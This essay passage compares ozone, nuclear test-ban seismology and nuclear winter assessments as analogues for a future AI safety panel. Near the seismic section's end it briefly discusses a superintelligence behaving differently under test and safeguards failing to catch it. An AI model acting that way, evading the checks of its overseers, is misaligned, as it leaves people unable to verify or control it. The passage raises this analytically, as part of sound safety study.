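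That changed in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, reported its reanalysis of the measurements. The panel found that total ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural variation, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and two years later the industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

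### What the panels had instead of a record of harm

The panels of the early 1980s had no record of ozone loss, but they had measurements of much of what would cause it. Johnston and colleagues had about 15 years of measurements showing CFCs building up in the air. Laboratories could study each reaction separately and repeat one another's work. Cicerone judged that field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis, even though estimates of the effect kept changing.

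A natural event had also provided evidence of catalytic ozone loss. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the Sun reached the upper atmosphere near the poles and produced nitric oxide there. A satellite recorded an almost immediate fall in ozone that lasted for weeks. Modellers later calculated the expected loss, and their results matched the observations very well below an altitude of 50 kilometres. The event did not involve CFCs, but it was an analogue in the previous section's sense because it showed that a catalytic cycle of the kind Molina and Rowland described could destroy ozone in the real stratosphere.

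CFC manufacturers paid for some of the research. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) describes their programme to investigate reaction rates and the sources and sinks of the relevant gases. This summary had reached its 21st revision by June 1985 and is among UNEP's meeting papers from the period. The companies had good reason to want low forecasts, but they could not easily dismiss a measured reaction rate that their own contractors could check.

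### What the missed hole says about forecasts

No model predicted the hole. One cause turned out to be a reaction between the two reservoir molecules: ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂. In winter the Antarctic stratosphere gets so cold that clouds form, and the reaction runs quickly on the cloud particles. It produces chlorine gas, which sunlight splits in spring. Johnston and colleagues had already listed this reaction. They knew it was very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory vessels, and they suggested it might also run on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They left it out of the calculations because nobody had measured its rate there.

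Their error ranges left it out as well. After allowing for disputed reaction rates and air movements, they suggested that the forecasts might be uncertain by as little as a factor of four, but added that uncertainties from unknown reactions "cannot be quantified." In Antarctica the observed loss was up to ten times what their model gave. A panel that publishes such a range should say that the range covers only the processes in the model, since governments may otherwise read it as a limit on how bad things could get.

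The Academy published its lowest forecast of ozone loss in February 1984, and by that October Farman's team had seen ozone collapse over Halley Bay. A government that adjusted its policy to each new estimate would have relaxed that policy just as the largest losses were appearing. Reason complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly", and this was fair criticism of the predicted size of the loss. But the case for action depended less on the size than on three findings that had not changed: CFCs persist, they release chlorine in the stratosphere, and chlorine destroys ozone.

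Forecasts can err in either direction, because a process left out of the calculations can make a danger smaller or larger than forecast. In the aircraft calculations, the chemistry of 1978 gave a gain in ozone where earlier and later versions gave a loss. The ozone case gives no general rule for telling in which direction an omission will shift a forecast.

Measuring the hole did not immediately fix the models either. *Theoretical Predictions*, a chapter of the 1989 assessment, says its calculations still excluded reactions on surfaces because the reaction rates were too uncertain. When the parties agreed to a full phase-out the following year, they had strong observations of damage, but the official forecasts omitted the main cause of the worst damage.

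### A treaty built to be corrected

The Protocol's drafters expected the science to change. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels, including the Scientific Assessment Panel, at least a year before each review. The parties can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide, and the result binds even the states that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. These rules meant that if a cut agreed in 1987 proved too small, the parties could correct it without a new treaty. An AI treaty could let its parties adjust limits in a similar way.

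The cycle also exposes assumptions that the treaty inherited from an earlier period. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the material would escape, and finds that these emissions are delaying recovery. In November 2026 the parties discussed another discrepancy. Countries report lower emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, than scientists infer from the atmosphere. The Ozone Secretariat says that the parties asked the panel for further analysis.

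A long record still needs interpretation. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies continue. The 2026 hole was nonetheless the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Researchers attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. His estimate depends on the same kind of chemical reasoning as the early forecasts, because the larger hole never formed and so could not be measured.

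### Aerosol injection: assessing something nobody has deployed

The panel has since returned to forecasting without an observational record. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles, usually sulphates, at high altitude. Nobody has done it at scale. In 2019 the parties asked for information on how such schemes might affect ozone, and the 2022 assessment included a chapter on the subject.

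Chemists have good reason to expect an effect. Reflective, a non-profit group that studies the proposal, explains that the particles provide surfaces on which the reservoir molecules release active chlorine. The particles also reduce the nitrogen oxides that would return chlorine to its reservoirs, and they warm the stratosphere, which lets in more water vapour. The closest analogues are large volcanic eruptions such as Pinatubo in 1991, after which ozone declined, but eruptions last for days and an injection programme might run for decades.

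The 2022 assessment's chapter on stratospheric aerosol injection projected the effects on ozone without claiming that any government would attempt it. If injection cooled the planet by 0.5°C over 20 years, October ozone over Antarctica would fall to about 1990s levels in the models. Continuing the programme could delay the ozone hole's recovery by 25 to 50 years. A later start would do less damage because less chlorine would remain. A large programme could increase winter ozone over the northern mid-latitudes. ScienceAlert reported the assessment as a warning that geoengineering could reverse the progress made under the Protocol.

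The panel has taken up the subject again in its 2026 assessment. NOAA, the US agency that helps produce the assessment, says on its web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* that it covers the effects of injection on ozone and the stratosphere, that the executive summary is out, and that the full report is due at the end of the year. Much about these effects remains uncertain. In a comparison by Bednarz (2026), three models with the same injection plan disagree on whether ozone over the tropics would rise or fall, though the changes are only a few Dobson units. Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026), in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection*, instead give every model the same prescribed particles, so that differences in how the models form and spread particles cannot obscure differences in their chemistry.

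Governments requested and received this assessment even though there was no deployment to observe. Unlike the CFC forecasts in 1987, it has not yet had to support a costly decision.

### How much of premise 1 survives

If premise 1 is about measurements of harm, it is false for the 1987 agreement. Governments froze CFC consumption and promised to halve it on the basis of forecasts of ozone loss whose size had changed several times in a decade. The premise fits the phase-out better. The parties agreed to end consumption entirely only after the aircraft flights and the Ozone Trends Panel, so measurements seem to have led to the second half of the cut.

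A weaker version of the premise also holds, because the ozone panels had many measurements of the system that would cause the harm. They could determine how much of each gas was present, test the reactions one at a time and check parts of their models against the existing stratosphere. Reaction rates measured in the laboratory also applied in the stratosphere, although this failed for the reaction that mattered most over Antarctica. An AI panel without a record of harm would be in a similar position only if results from tests on today's systems also applied to much more capable ones.

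## Seismic panels: large conclusions from few underground tests

In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to advise their governments on whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. The hardest case was a bomb exploded deep underground, and there had been only one such contained explosion. The scientists nevertheless agreed on a design for a worldwide monitoring system, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened treaty negotiations that October. Over the next year and a half, as more measurements came in, the scientific agreement broke down.

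### How seismologists detect a buried explosion

A deep enough explosion traps its radioactive debris, so distant observers have to rely on the waves it sends through the Earth. The fastest are P-waves, which squeeze and stretch rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S-waves are slower and shake the rock sideways. Surface waves spread along the ground.

Seismologists first pick these signals out of the background noise at each station, then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The second step proved difficult after Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.) The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier only up to 400 kilometres away. After other scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording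 from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of similar strength within 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's.

The arrival times of seismic waves at several stations give an event's position and depth. An event more than 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion, but depth estimates can be badly wrong. In December 1961 the United States exploded a bomb called Gnome about 350 metres under New Mexico. Seismologists, who did not yet know how much wave speeds varied between regions, estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

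For shallow events, the Geneva experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Noise often hides this first movement. Research published in 1963 and later provided a better method by showing that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes with P-waves of the same size. Seismologists measure the two kinds of wave on separate logarithmic scales, body-wave magnitude (*m*b) and surface-wave magnitude. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1.

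Body-wave magnitude also gives an estimate of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m*b = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10, and seismologists find the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) gives *b* as 0.75 for most tests above a kiloton. It gives *a* as 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan, where P-waves travel efficiently, and 4.05 for Nevada, where they do not. The same magnitude implies a yield about 3.4 times larger in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. In 1958 the experts had only one explosion to work from, and finding both constants requires at least two.

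### The Geneva experts and a single explosion

The delegations disagreed about how far they could extrapolate. The Soviet scientists thought that theory and recordings of TNT explosions would show what a monitoring network could do. The Americans replied that even the Rainier data were too inconsistent to show this.

Their proposed networks differed just as much. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the atmosphere, and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor the underground ones. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90% of events equivalent to a kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed this network could identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent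 to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 events a year and the American side at 100.

Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's. The system had authority in the sense defined earlier, because governments with opposed interests used it as the starting point for negotiations. The first Soviet draft treaty also relied on it for verification. This counts against premise 1 of the objection, that panels owe their authority to measured data.

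But the agreement was weaker than it looked. The Soviet government regarded the conference as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans thought its purpose was to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The experts did not settle who would decide when to send inspectors, and they did not discuss deliberate evasion. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, complained that a bootlegger has a great advantage over the police.

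### Hardtack II and the loss of agreement

In October 1958 the United States set off eight underground explosions in the Hardtack II test series, but only Blanca (19 kilotons) and Logan (5 kilotons) gave seismic data good enough to assess the Geneva system. American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude and reduced it from 4.25 to 4.06. Earthquakes become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the lower estimate meant that more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given yield. The seismologists also decided that the first ground movement had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice, to be reliable.

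On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the system's 90% threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than to 5. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, soon gave Congress even more discouraging figures. Richards and Zavales compare his estimates with what seismologists later accepted.

| Quantity | Romney, 1959–60 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
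| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a network like Penney's could reliably detect | 4–4.5 | 3–3.5 |
| Yield corresponding to magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 in Kazakhstan |
| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China that could pass for a 5-kiloton test | 100–500 | about 0 |

All four errors made a ban look harder to police. Some are clear only in hindsight, since nobody in 1959 had the surface-wave method. But seismologists could have improved the earthquake counts without new explosions. American seismologists had extrapolated their estimates for the Soviet Union from records of 1932 and 1936. When seismologists used newer records in 1962, the estimated number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40. The American seismologists overestimated the danger they were assessing,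 unlike the ozone models, which underestimated the danger over Antarctica.

The Soviet side refused to consider the Hardtack data, on the grounds that the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified at Geneva. A joint working group met in late 1959 and argued over which stations to count. A layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves that arrive between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out stations in this "shadow zone", whose weaker readings lowered the average magnitude, while the Americans wanted to include every station. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so each delegation attached its own.

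The United States then proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75. Magnitude was a proxy for yield, but a less accurate one than either side knew. According to the later figures in the table, the limit would have allowed the Soviet Union tests of up to about 2.5 kilotons at its main test site and the United States tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests. Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a complete ban, though the American and Soviet governments also failed to agree on inspections. Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

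Diplomats had failed to ban underground tests, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them, about one a week. The recordings gave seismologists an observational record and helped make seismology a far more exact science. By the late 1960s, its methods met the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963.

More data had led to less agreement, but the data were not necessarily harmful in themselves. They came from one side's tests, after the expert conference had dissolved, and they undermined a system on which negotiations had already begun. There was no standing panel that both sides trusted to check them.

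### Decoupling: a way to cheat that nobody had tried

While the diplomats argued about Hardtack, Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, described a way to hide a test. In an ordinary underground explosion, the blast melts and crushes the nearby rock, which shifts permanently and sends out strong waves. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the wall stays below the rock's elastic limit. The wall gives slightly and springs back, so the distant signal is much weaker. This is called decoupling. Latter's group calculated that it could reduce the signal's amplitude by a factor of about 300, known as the decoupling factor.

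Nobody had carried out such an explosion, and the case rested on the theory of elasticity and a few measurements from Rainier. In March 1959 a panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner examined the idea. Its members included Latter, Romney and Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban. Berkner sent the panel's report to President Eisenhower's science adviser in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The report includes a calculation that gives a factor of about 700. Taken at face value, that would let a 3.5-megaton explosion pass under a 5-kiloton threshold.

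The panel concluded that a cavity could weaken the signal by "a factor of ten or more". It said much greater reductions were possible in principle, but did not present 700 as its finding. It had some evidence for a factor of ten, because one Hardtack II shot had produced a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield, though no one had tried to muffle it. The panel said it was "entirely ignorant" of how often rock has cracks that would spoil the effect, and it could not explain why its theory predicted shocks 30 times weaker than those observed from explosions in the air. It asked for tests with chemical explosives first and nuclear ones later.

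Governments reacted to the hypothesis well before those nuclear tests. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* called it "a new kind of uncertainty" that required a re-examination of the Geneva system. When Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the working group in 1959, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted it but said there was no proof it would work in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways around it. As late as March 1963, Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200.

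### What the tests found

The first tests, called Cowboy, used 20 to 2,000 pounds of chemical explosive in two spherical cavities in salt. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reported a decoupling factor of about 120, and *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, a journal article on the same tests, gives 100. Latter nevertheless kept 300 as the best estimate. His prediction had compared a cavity in salt with a shot packed tightly into tuff, the soft volcanic rock at Rainier, whereas Cowboy compared it with a packed shot in salt. He explained the difference by supposing that packed shots produced signals two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff. But Gnome, a 3-kiloton packed shot in salt in New Mexico in 1961, produced a stronger signal than Logan, a 5-kiloton shot in tuff. The stronger signal may have come partly from the region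 rather than the rock, but the result still removed much of the support for Latter's explanation.

The nuclear test took place in two stages in a Mississippi salt dome. In October 1964 a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In December 1966 a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling exploded inside it. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes a third shot for comparison, which used about two tons of chemical explosive in a nearby drill hole.

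Just before Sterling, scientists computed a decoupling factor of about 125. The measured factor was about 72, according to the National Research Council, so the prediction was about 1.7 times too high. The theory did better at predicting the frequency at which the signal starts to fade. The first analysis of Sterling, a small and well-instrumented test, put that frequency at a quarter of the predicted value. In 1987, two decades after the test, *Sterling revisited* traced this discrepancy to a mistake in handling noise and found almost perfect agreement.

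Suppose someone fires a one-kiloton explosion in eastern Kazakhstan. Since log 1 is zero, the formula gives 4.45 + 0.75 × 0 = 4.45 for an ordinary shot. Magnitude is a logarithm of amplitude, so dividing the amplitude by 70 means subtracting log 70, or 1.85:

4.45 − 1.85 = 2.60

The muffled kiloton looks like an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons, or 1/70 of a kiloton, at the same depth. For different yields at the same depth, the slope is 1.0, which again gives a magnitude of 2.60. Putting 1/70 of a kiloton into the formula would wrongly give 3.07, because the formula's slope of 0.75 reflects testers' practice of burying larger bombs deeper. For Azgir, a site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union tested in salt, the National Research Council gives 2.4, because the extra depth there lowers the magnitude by about another 0.2.

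According to the same body, roughly 500 seismic events a day reach magnitude 2.6 worldwide. An explosion of that magnitude would have been far below any threshold proposed in 1960. By 2012, seismologists monitoring from within about 1,600 kilometres could usually detect events down to about magnitude 2.8, and the international network could detect a one-kiloton explosion fully decoupled in a cavity at the Russian Arctic test site. Nearby stations also have the advantage of recording high frequencies, which a cavity muffles less than low ones.

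The Soviet Union had tested decoupling at a larger scale with two explosions at Azgir, which *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* compares with Salmon and Sterling. The first, in 1971, had a yield of 64 kilotons and made a cavity about 74 metres across. The second, in 1976, had a yield of 8 to 10 kilotons and took place inside that cavity, which was two to three times too small for full decoupling.

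| Test | Calculated factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cowboy (chemical, up to 2,000 pounds) | 300, relative to tuff | 100–120, relative to salt |
| Sterling (0.38 kilotons) | about 125 | about 72 |
| Azgir, 1976 (8–10 kilotons) | 50–65 | 12–15 |

The calculations for Azgir are more recent, and although their designers had adjusted them to match Sterling, they were still about four times too high. Latter had also misjudged how an undersized cavity would behave. In Cowboy, a charge about 15 times too large for its cavity still produced a factor of 30, so he argued that a 20-kiloton bomb could go undetected in a cavity meant for one or two. At Azgir the mismatch was far smaller, yet the factor was less than half of what one would expect from Cowboy. Both predictions were based on real tests, but the Azgir explosion was more than 20 times larger than Sterling and thousands of times larger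 than any charge in Cowboy.

### A panel that ran its own trials

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. No comprehensive nuclear test ban existed, and negotiations would not produce a treaty text for another 20 years. The group's members came from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral states. They left governments to judge whether monitoring was good enough for a treaty.

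The group tested its designs in three trials. From October to December 1984, 37 countries sent one another simple measurements, such as the arrival times and amplitudes of waves, over the network that meteorologists used for weather data. In the second trial, in 1991, 34 countries exchanged full recordings, and four experimental data centres tried to combine them into a common list of events. Because of that experience, the group chose a simpler design with one international centre. The third trial, which tested this design, began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its stations recorded French and Chinese nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996.

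The treaty's monitoring system grew out of this work. It has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that supply it on request. The treaty also keeps the division of labour between scientists and states. The international centre reports events, and member states decide whether any was a nuclear explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the 50 primary stations should detect smaller events than anyone in 1960 expected the Geneva plan's 170 posts to detect.

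Premise 1 fits this group much better than it fits the experts of 1958, because by 1976 seismologists had recorded hundreds of underground tests. The trials also measured how well the monitoring system worked, which the group could learn without waiting for anyone to break a treaty. Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification.

### Small tests and hidden adversaries

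The decoupling tests show that scientists can sometimes investigate a hypothetical danger safely by making it small. Cowboy began with 20 pounds of explosive, and its designers knew from physics that they had to track the pressure on the cavity wall relative to the strength of the rock as they scaled up. AI researchers can likewise build a small system with a dangerous trait and test whether a safeguard catches it. But they have no equivalent of the elastic limit to mark where results from a small system stop applying to a larger one, and Azgir shows that calculations can fail even when such a limit is known. A panel has good reason to distrust a safeguard that fails in a small test, but it learns much less from a success about whether the safeguard would work on a superintelligence.

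Test-ban scientists also had to consider how a country might hide its tests. Berkner's panel listed many possible methods, including testing during large earthquakes and firing several bombs in a confusing pattern. By 2012 the National Research Council thought that, apart from tests too small to detect, only decoupling and hiding a test among mining explosions deserved serious discussion. It assessed decoupling by examining what a cheating country would have to do. Washing out a salt cavity for the explosion takes about seven cubic feet of water for each cubic foot of salt. The country would also have to dispose of the brine, prevent radioactive gas from leaking through cracks, and ensure that everyone involved kept the secret.

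The council's seismologists judged that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, with the seismic signal reduced by factors of 50 to 100, were not credible for the countries that most worried the United States. Other specialists have thought larger evasive tests feasible, though most agree that the method is impractical above 10 kilotons. A country planning to cheat would also lack data, and would have to rely on a single small successful test in Mississippi as evidence that its own test would stay hidden.

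The same reasoning applies fairly well to a state that trains a banned AI in secret. Such a project would need chips, electricity and skilled staff, and a panel could estimate how easily inspectors would notice each. It could also run trials in which one team tries to hide a large training run and another tries to find it. But training computation is only a proxy for capability, so a cap on it could allow very different levels of capability depending on the developer's algorithms, just as the 4.75 magnitude limit would have allowed different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

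The seismologists' method of listing the obstacles to cheating carries over badly when the adversary is the AI system itself, as it would be if a system behaved differently under test. Seismologists could estimate the limits of what a cheating government could do because they knew roughly what people can dig, buy and keep secret. A panel that drew up a similar list for a superintelligence would be listing things that are hard for humans, and many of them might not be hard for the system.

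## Nuclear winter: a catastrophe assessed by its causal steps

Seismologists could test decoupling with a small bomb in a salt cavity, but nuclear winter can't be tested on a small scale because smoke from one burning city would barely affect the world's climate, and no government would burn a hundred cities as a test. Scientists have therefore split the hypothesis into steps, from the choice of targets to the loss of harvests, and estimated each step from the available evidence. After more than forty years, they largely agree on how the climate would respond to a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere, but two leading groups' estimates of how much soot a regional war would put there differ by a factor of about 25.

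### From warheads to harvests

The chain runs as follows.

1. A war scenario fixes the number of weapons, their yields and their targets.
2. Heat and blast start fires. Some may merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind from all sides.
3. The fires burn part of the available fuel, such as buildings, vehicles and trees.
4. The burning fuel gives off smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly.
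5. Hot air lifts the smoke. Rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years.
6. The soot blocks sunlight, and the land below becomes colder and drier.
7. Crops fail. How many people starve depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report that Congress requested, is the most recent full review of the subject and groups these steps into six stages.

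Steps 2 to 5 together give the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, *M*, as a product of five factors:

*M* = *A* × *L* × *f* × *e* × *s*

Here *A* is the area burned, *L* the fuel on each square kilometre, *f* the fraction of that fuel that burns, *e* the soot from each tonne burned, and *s* the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. Suppose a war burns 100,000 square kilometres of city with 40,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. That area holds 4 billion tonnes of fuel. If half of the fuel burns, 2% of what burns becomes soot, and half of the soot reaches the stratosphere, *M* is 20 million tonnes.

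Writing it this way lets different specialists work on different factors. Surveyors can count what is in buildings, and laboratories can burn samples and weigh the soot. If someone finds a better figure for one factor, nobody has to redo the rest.

### How the errors combine

If each of the five estimates is uncertain by a factor of two, the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. Multiplying the estimates adds their logarithms, and independent errors that add combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Five equal errors therefore produce a total error √5 times as large as a single one on the logarithmic scale, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. The true value behind the example's 20 million tonnes would probably lie between 4 million and 94 million.

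Independent errors partly cancel because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If all five were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the range would run from 0.6 million to 640 million tonnes.

In a real fire the factors are linked. A dense city has more fuel per square kilometre, which can make the fire hotter, and a hotter fire lifts its smoke higher. If the errors in *L*, *f* and *s* rose and fell together, they would act as one error three times as large, and the total uncertainty would be 2^√11, or a factor of ten.

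By the same arithmetic, choosing a cautious value at every step produces an extreme estimate. For each of five factors, suppose an analyst picks a high value that has only a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product of those values has about one chance in 8,500 of being too low. A panel that published it as a prudent upper estimate would be giving governments a far more extreme figure than that label suggests. Choosing a reassuringly low value each time would be just as wrong in the other direction.

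Estimates of the soot from a nuclear war can vary widely even when estimates of the darkness it causes do not. The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke is exp(−τ), where the optical depth τ is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. Doubling τ from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the light lost, from 10% to 18%. Doubling it from 5 to 10 cuts the light that gets through from 0.7% to 0.005%, but the ground is dark in both cases, though more soot would make the darkness last longer. The National Academies write that uncertainty compounds along the whole pathway, but they also describe this saturation in the largest wars. For the smallest wars, they see robust evidence of cooling of less than a tenth of a degree, so the mass of soot matters most for wars between these extremes.

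### Estimates from the 1980s

Paul Crutzen and John Birks began the field in 1982 with *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*. *O que é inverno nuclear?*, an explainer in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, gives their main figures. Fires burning a million square kilometres of forest would release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke, which would reduce the noon sunlight beneath it by 50 to 99%. By the formula above, these losses correspond to optical depths of 0.7 and 4.6, a nearly sevenfold range. The mass of smoke varies only by a factor of two, so the rest of the range must come from other assumptions, presumably about how the smoke spreads and how much light it absorbs. Crutzen and Birks did not calculate how far temperatures would fall.

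Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so a year later in *Nuclear Winter*, which gave the hypothesis its name and is usually known as TTAPS, after their initials. In their baseline war of 5,000 megatons, fires produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C. The choice of targets mattered far more than the total explosive power. A war of only 100 megatons aimed entirely at cities produced about two thirds as much smoke as the baseline, enough to keep land below freezing for months even in summer.

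TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, a single column of air with no winds and no nearby sea to supply warmth. *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), a review by the US National Research Council, estimated that a 6,500-megaton war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a plausible range of 20 million to 650 million. The top of that range is about 32 times the bottom, somewhat wider than the 22-fold spread that five independent factor-of-two errors would give. The council concluded that severe effects across the northern temperate zone were a real possibility, and that its numbers were only a rough indication of how serious they might be.

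The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) extended the causal chain to food. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries contributed to its *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. They found that famine could kill more people than the explosions, including people in countries that were not bombed. Crops such as rice can fail if the growing season is only a few degrees colder, so crop failure and famine did not depend on the extreme cold predicted in TTAPS.

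Better climate models then lowered the estimated cooling. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model in which oceans supplied heat and rain removed smoke. The average July cooling over northern mid-latitude land was about 12°C, roughly a third of earlier figures. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", but they still expected the indirect effects of a nuclear war to threaten the world as a whole more than the explosions would. Because a few degrees of cooling can ruin a rice harvest, a lower estimate of cooling does not reduce the expected famine in proportion.

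It is harder to say how far this research influenced governments. Superinteressante credits the studies with contributing to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but the treaty had many causes, including a new Soviet leadership, and nobody has isolated the effect of the climate research. In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Department of Defense accepted that a nuclear winter was possible, then argued that this supported its existing policies, including missile defence. In the terms of premise 3, a government with an interest in rejecting the finding accepted part of it as a starting point but changed no policy as a result.

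### Fires as partial tests

Real fires can test individual steps of the chain. The most obvious analogues are the fires that American bombers started in Japanese cities in 1945. Alan Robock and Brian Zambri, in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (2018), estimated that raids on 69 cities burned 461 square kilometres and sent about half a million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They could not detect a clear cooling, but they would not expect to, because the predicted effect was about the size of the year-to-year variation in temperature and few instruments were measuring sunlight at the time. The result is therefore compatible with both the theory and a much weaker version of it.

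A more public test came in early 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. On American television that January, before most of the fires, Sagan warned that smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, on the same programme, predicted that the smoke would rise about a kilometre and rain out within days. Modellers at the British Meteorological Office thought the effects would be serious in the Gulf region but not worldwide.

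The modellers' predictions were the most accurate. Smoke made midday as dark as night in places and lowered temperatures under the plume by several degrees, but nearly all of it stayed below about 6 kilometres, and Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan later acknowledged that he had been wrong. He had overestimated how high the smoke would rise, which is step 5 of the chain. Critics took the episode as a refutation of nuclear winter, which goes too far, because hundreds of separate well fires in a desert do not behave like one fire covering a whole city. But it did show that a prominent scientist could apply the theory to a real event and get one of its steps wrong.

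Twenty-six years later the same step gave a different result. On 12 August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia set off thunderclouds that carried about 300,000 tonnes of smoke to an altitude of some 12 kilometres. Over the next two months the smoke rose to 23 kilometres because sunlight heated its soot, which warmed the surrounding air and made it buoyant. Nuclear winter models had included this "self-lofting" since the 1980s, but nobody had seen it on such a scale in the stratosphere. Pengfei Yu, Toon, Robock and colleagues modelled the event in *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere* (2019) and matched the speed of the rise only when soot made up 2% of the smoke.

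The fires also led to a reassuring correction to the theory, because their smoke disappeared sooner than expected. Satellites could follow it for more than eight months, but its lifetime was 40% shorter than a standard model predicted. Yu and colleagues attributed this to reactions with ozone that destroy the organic part of the smoke. How much this matters for a nuclear war depends on how much of the smoke from burning cities would be organic.

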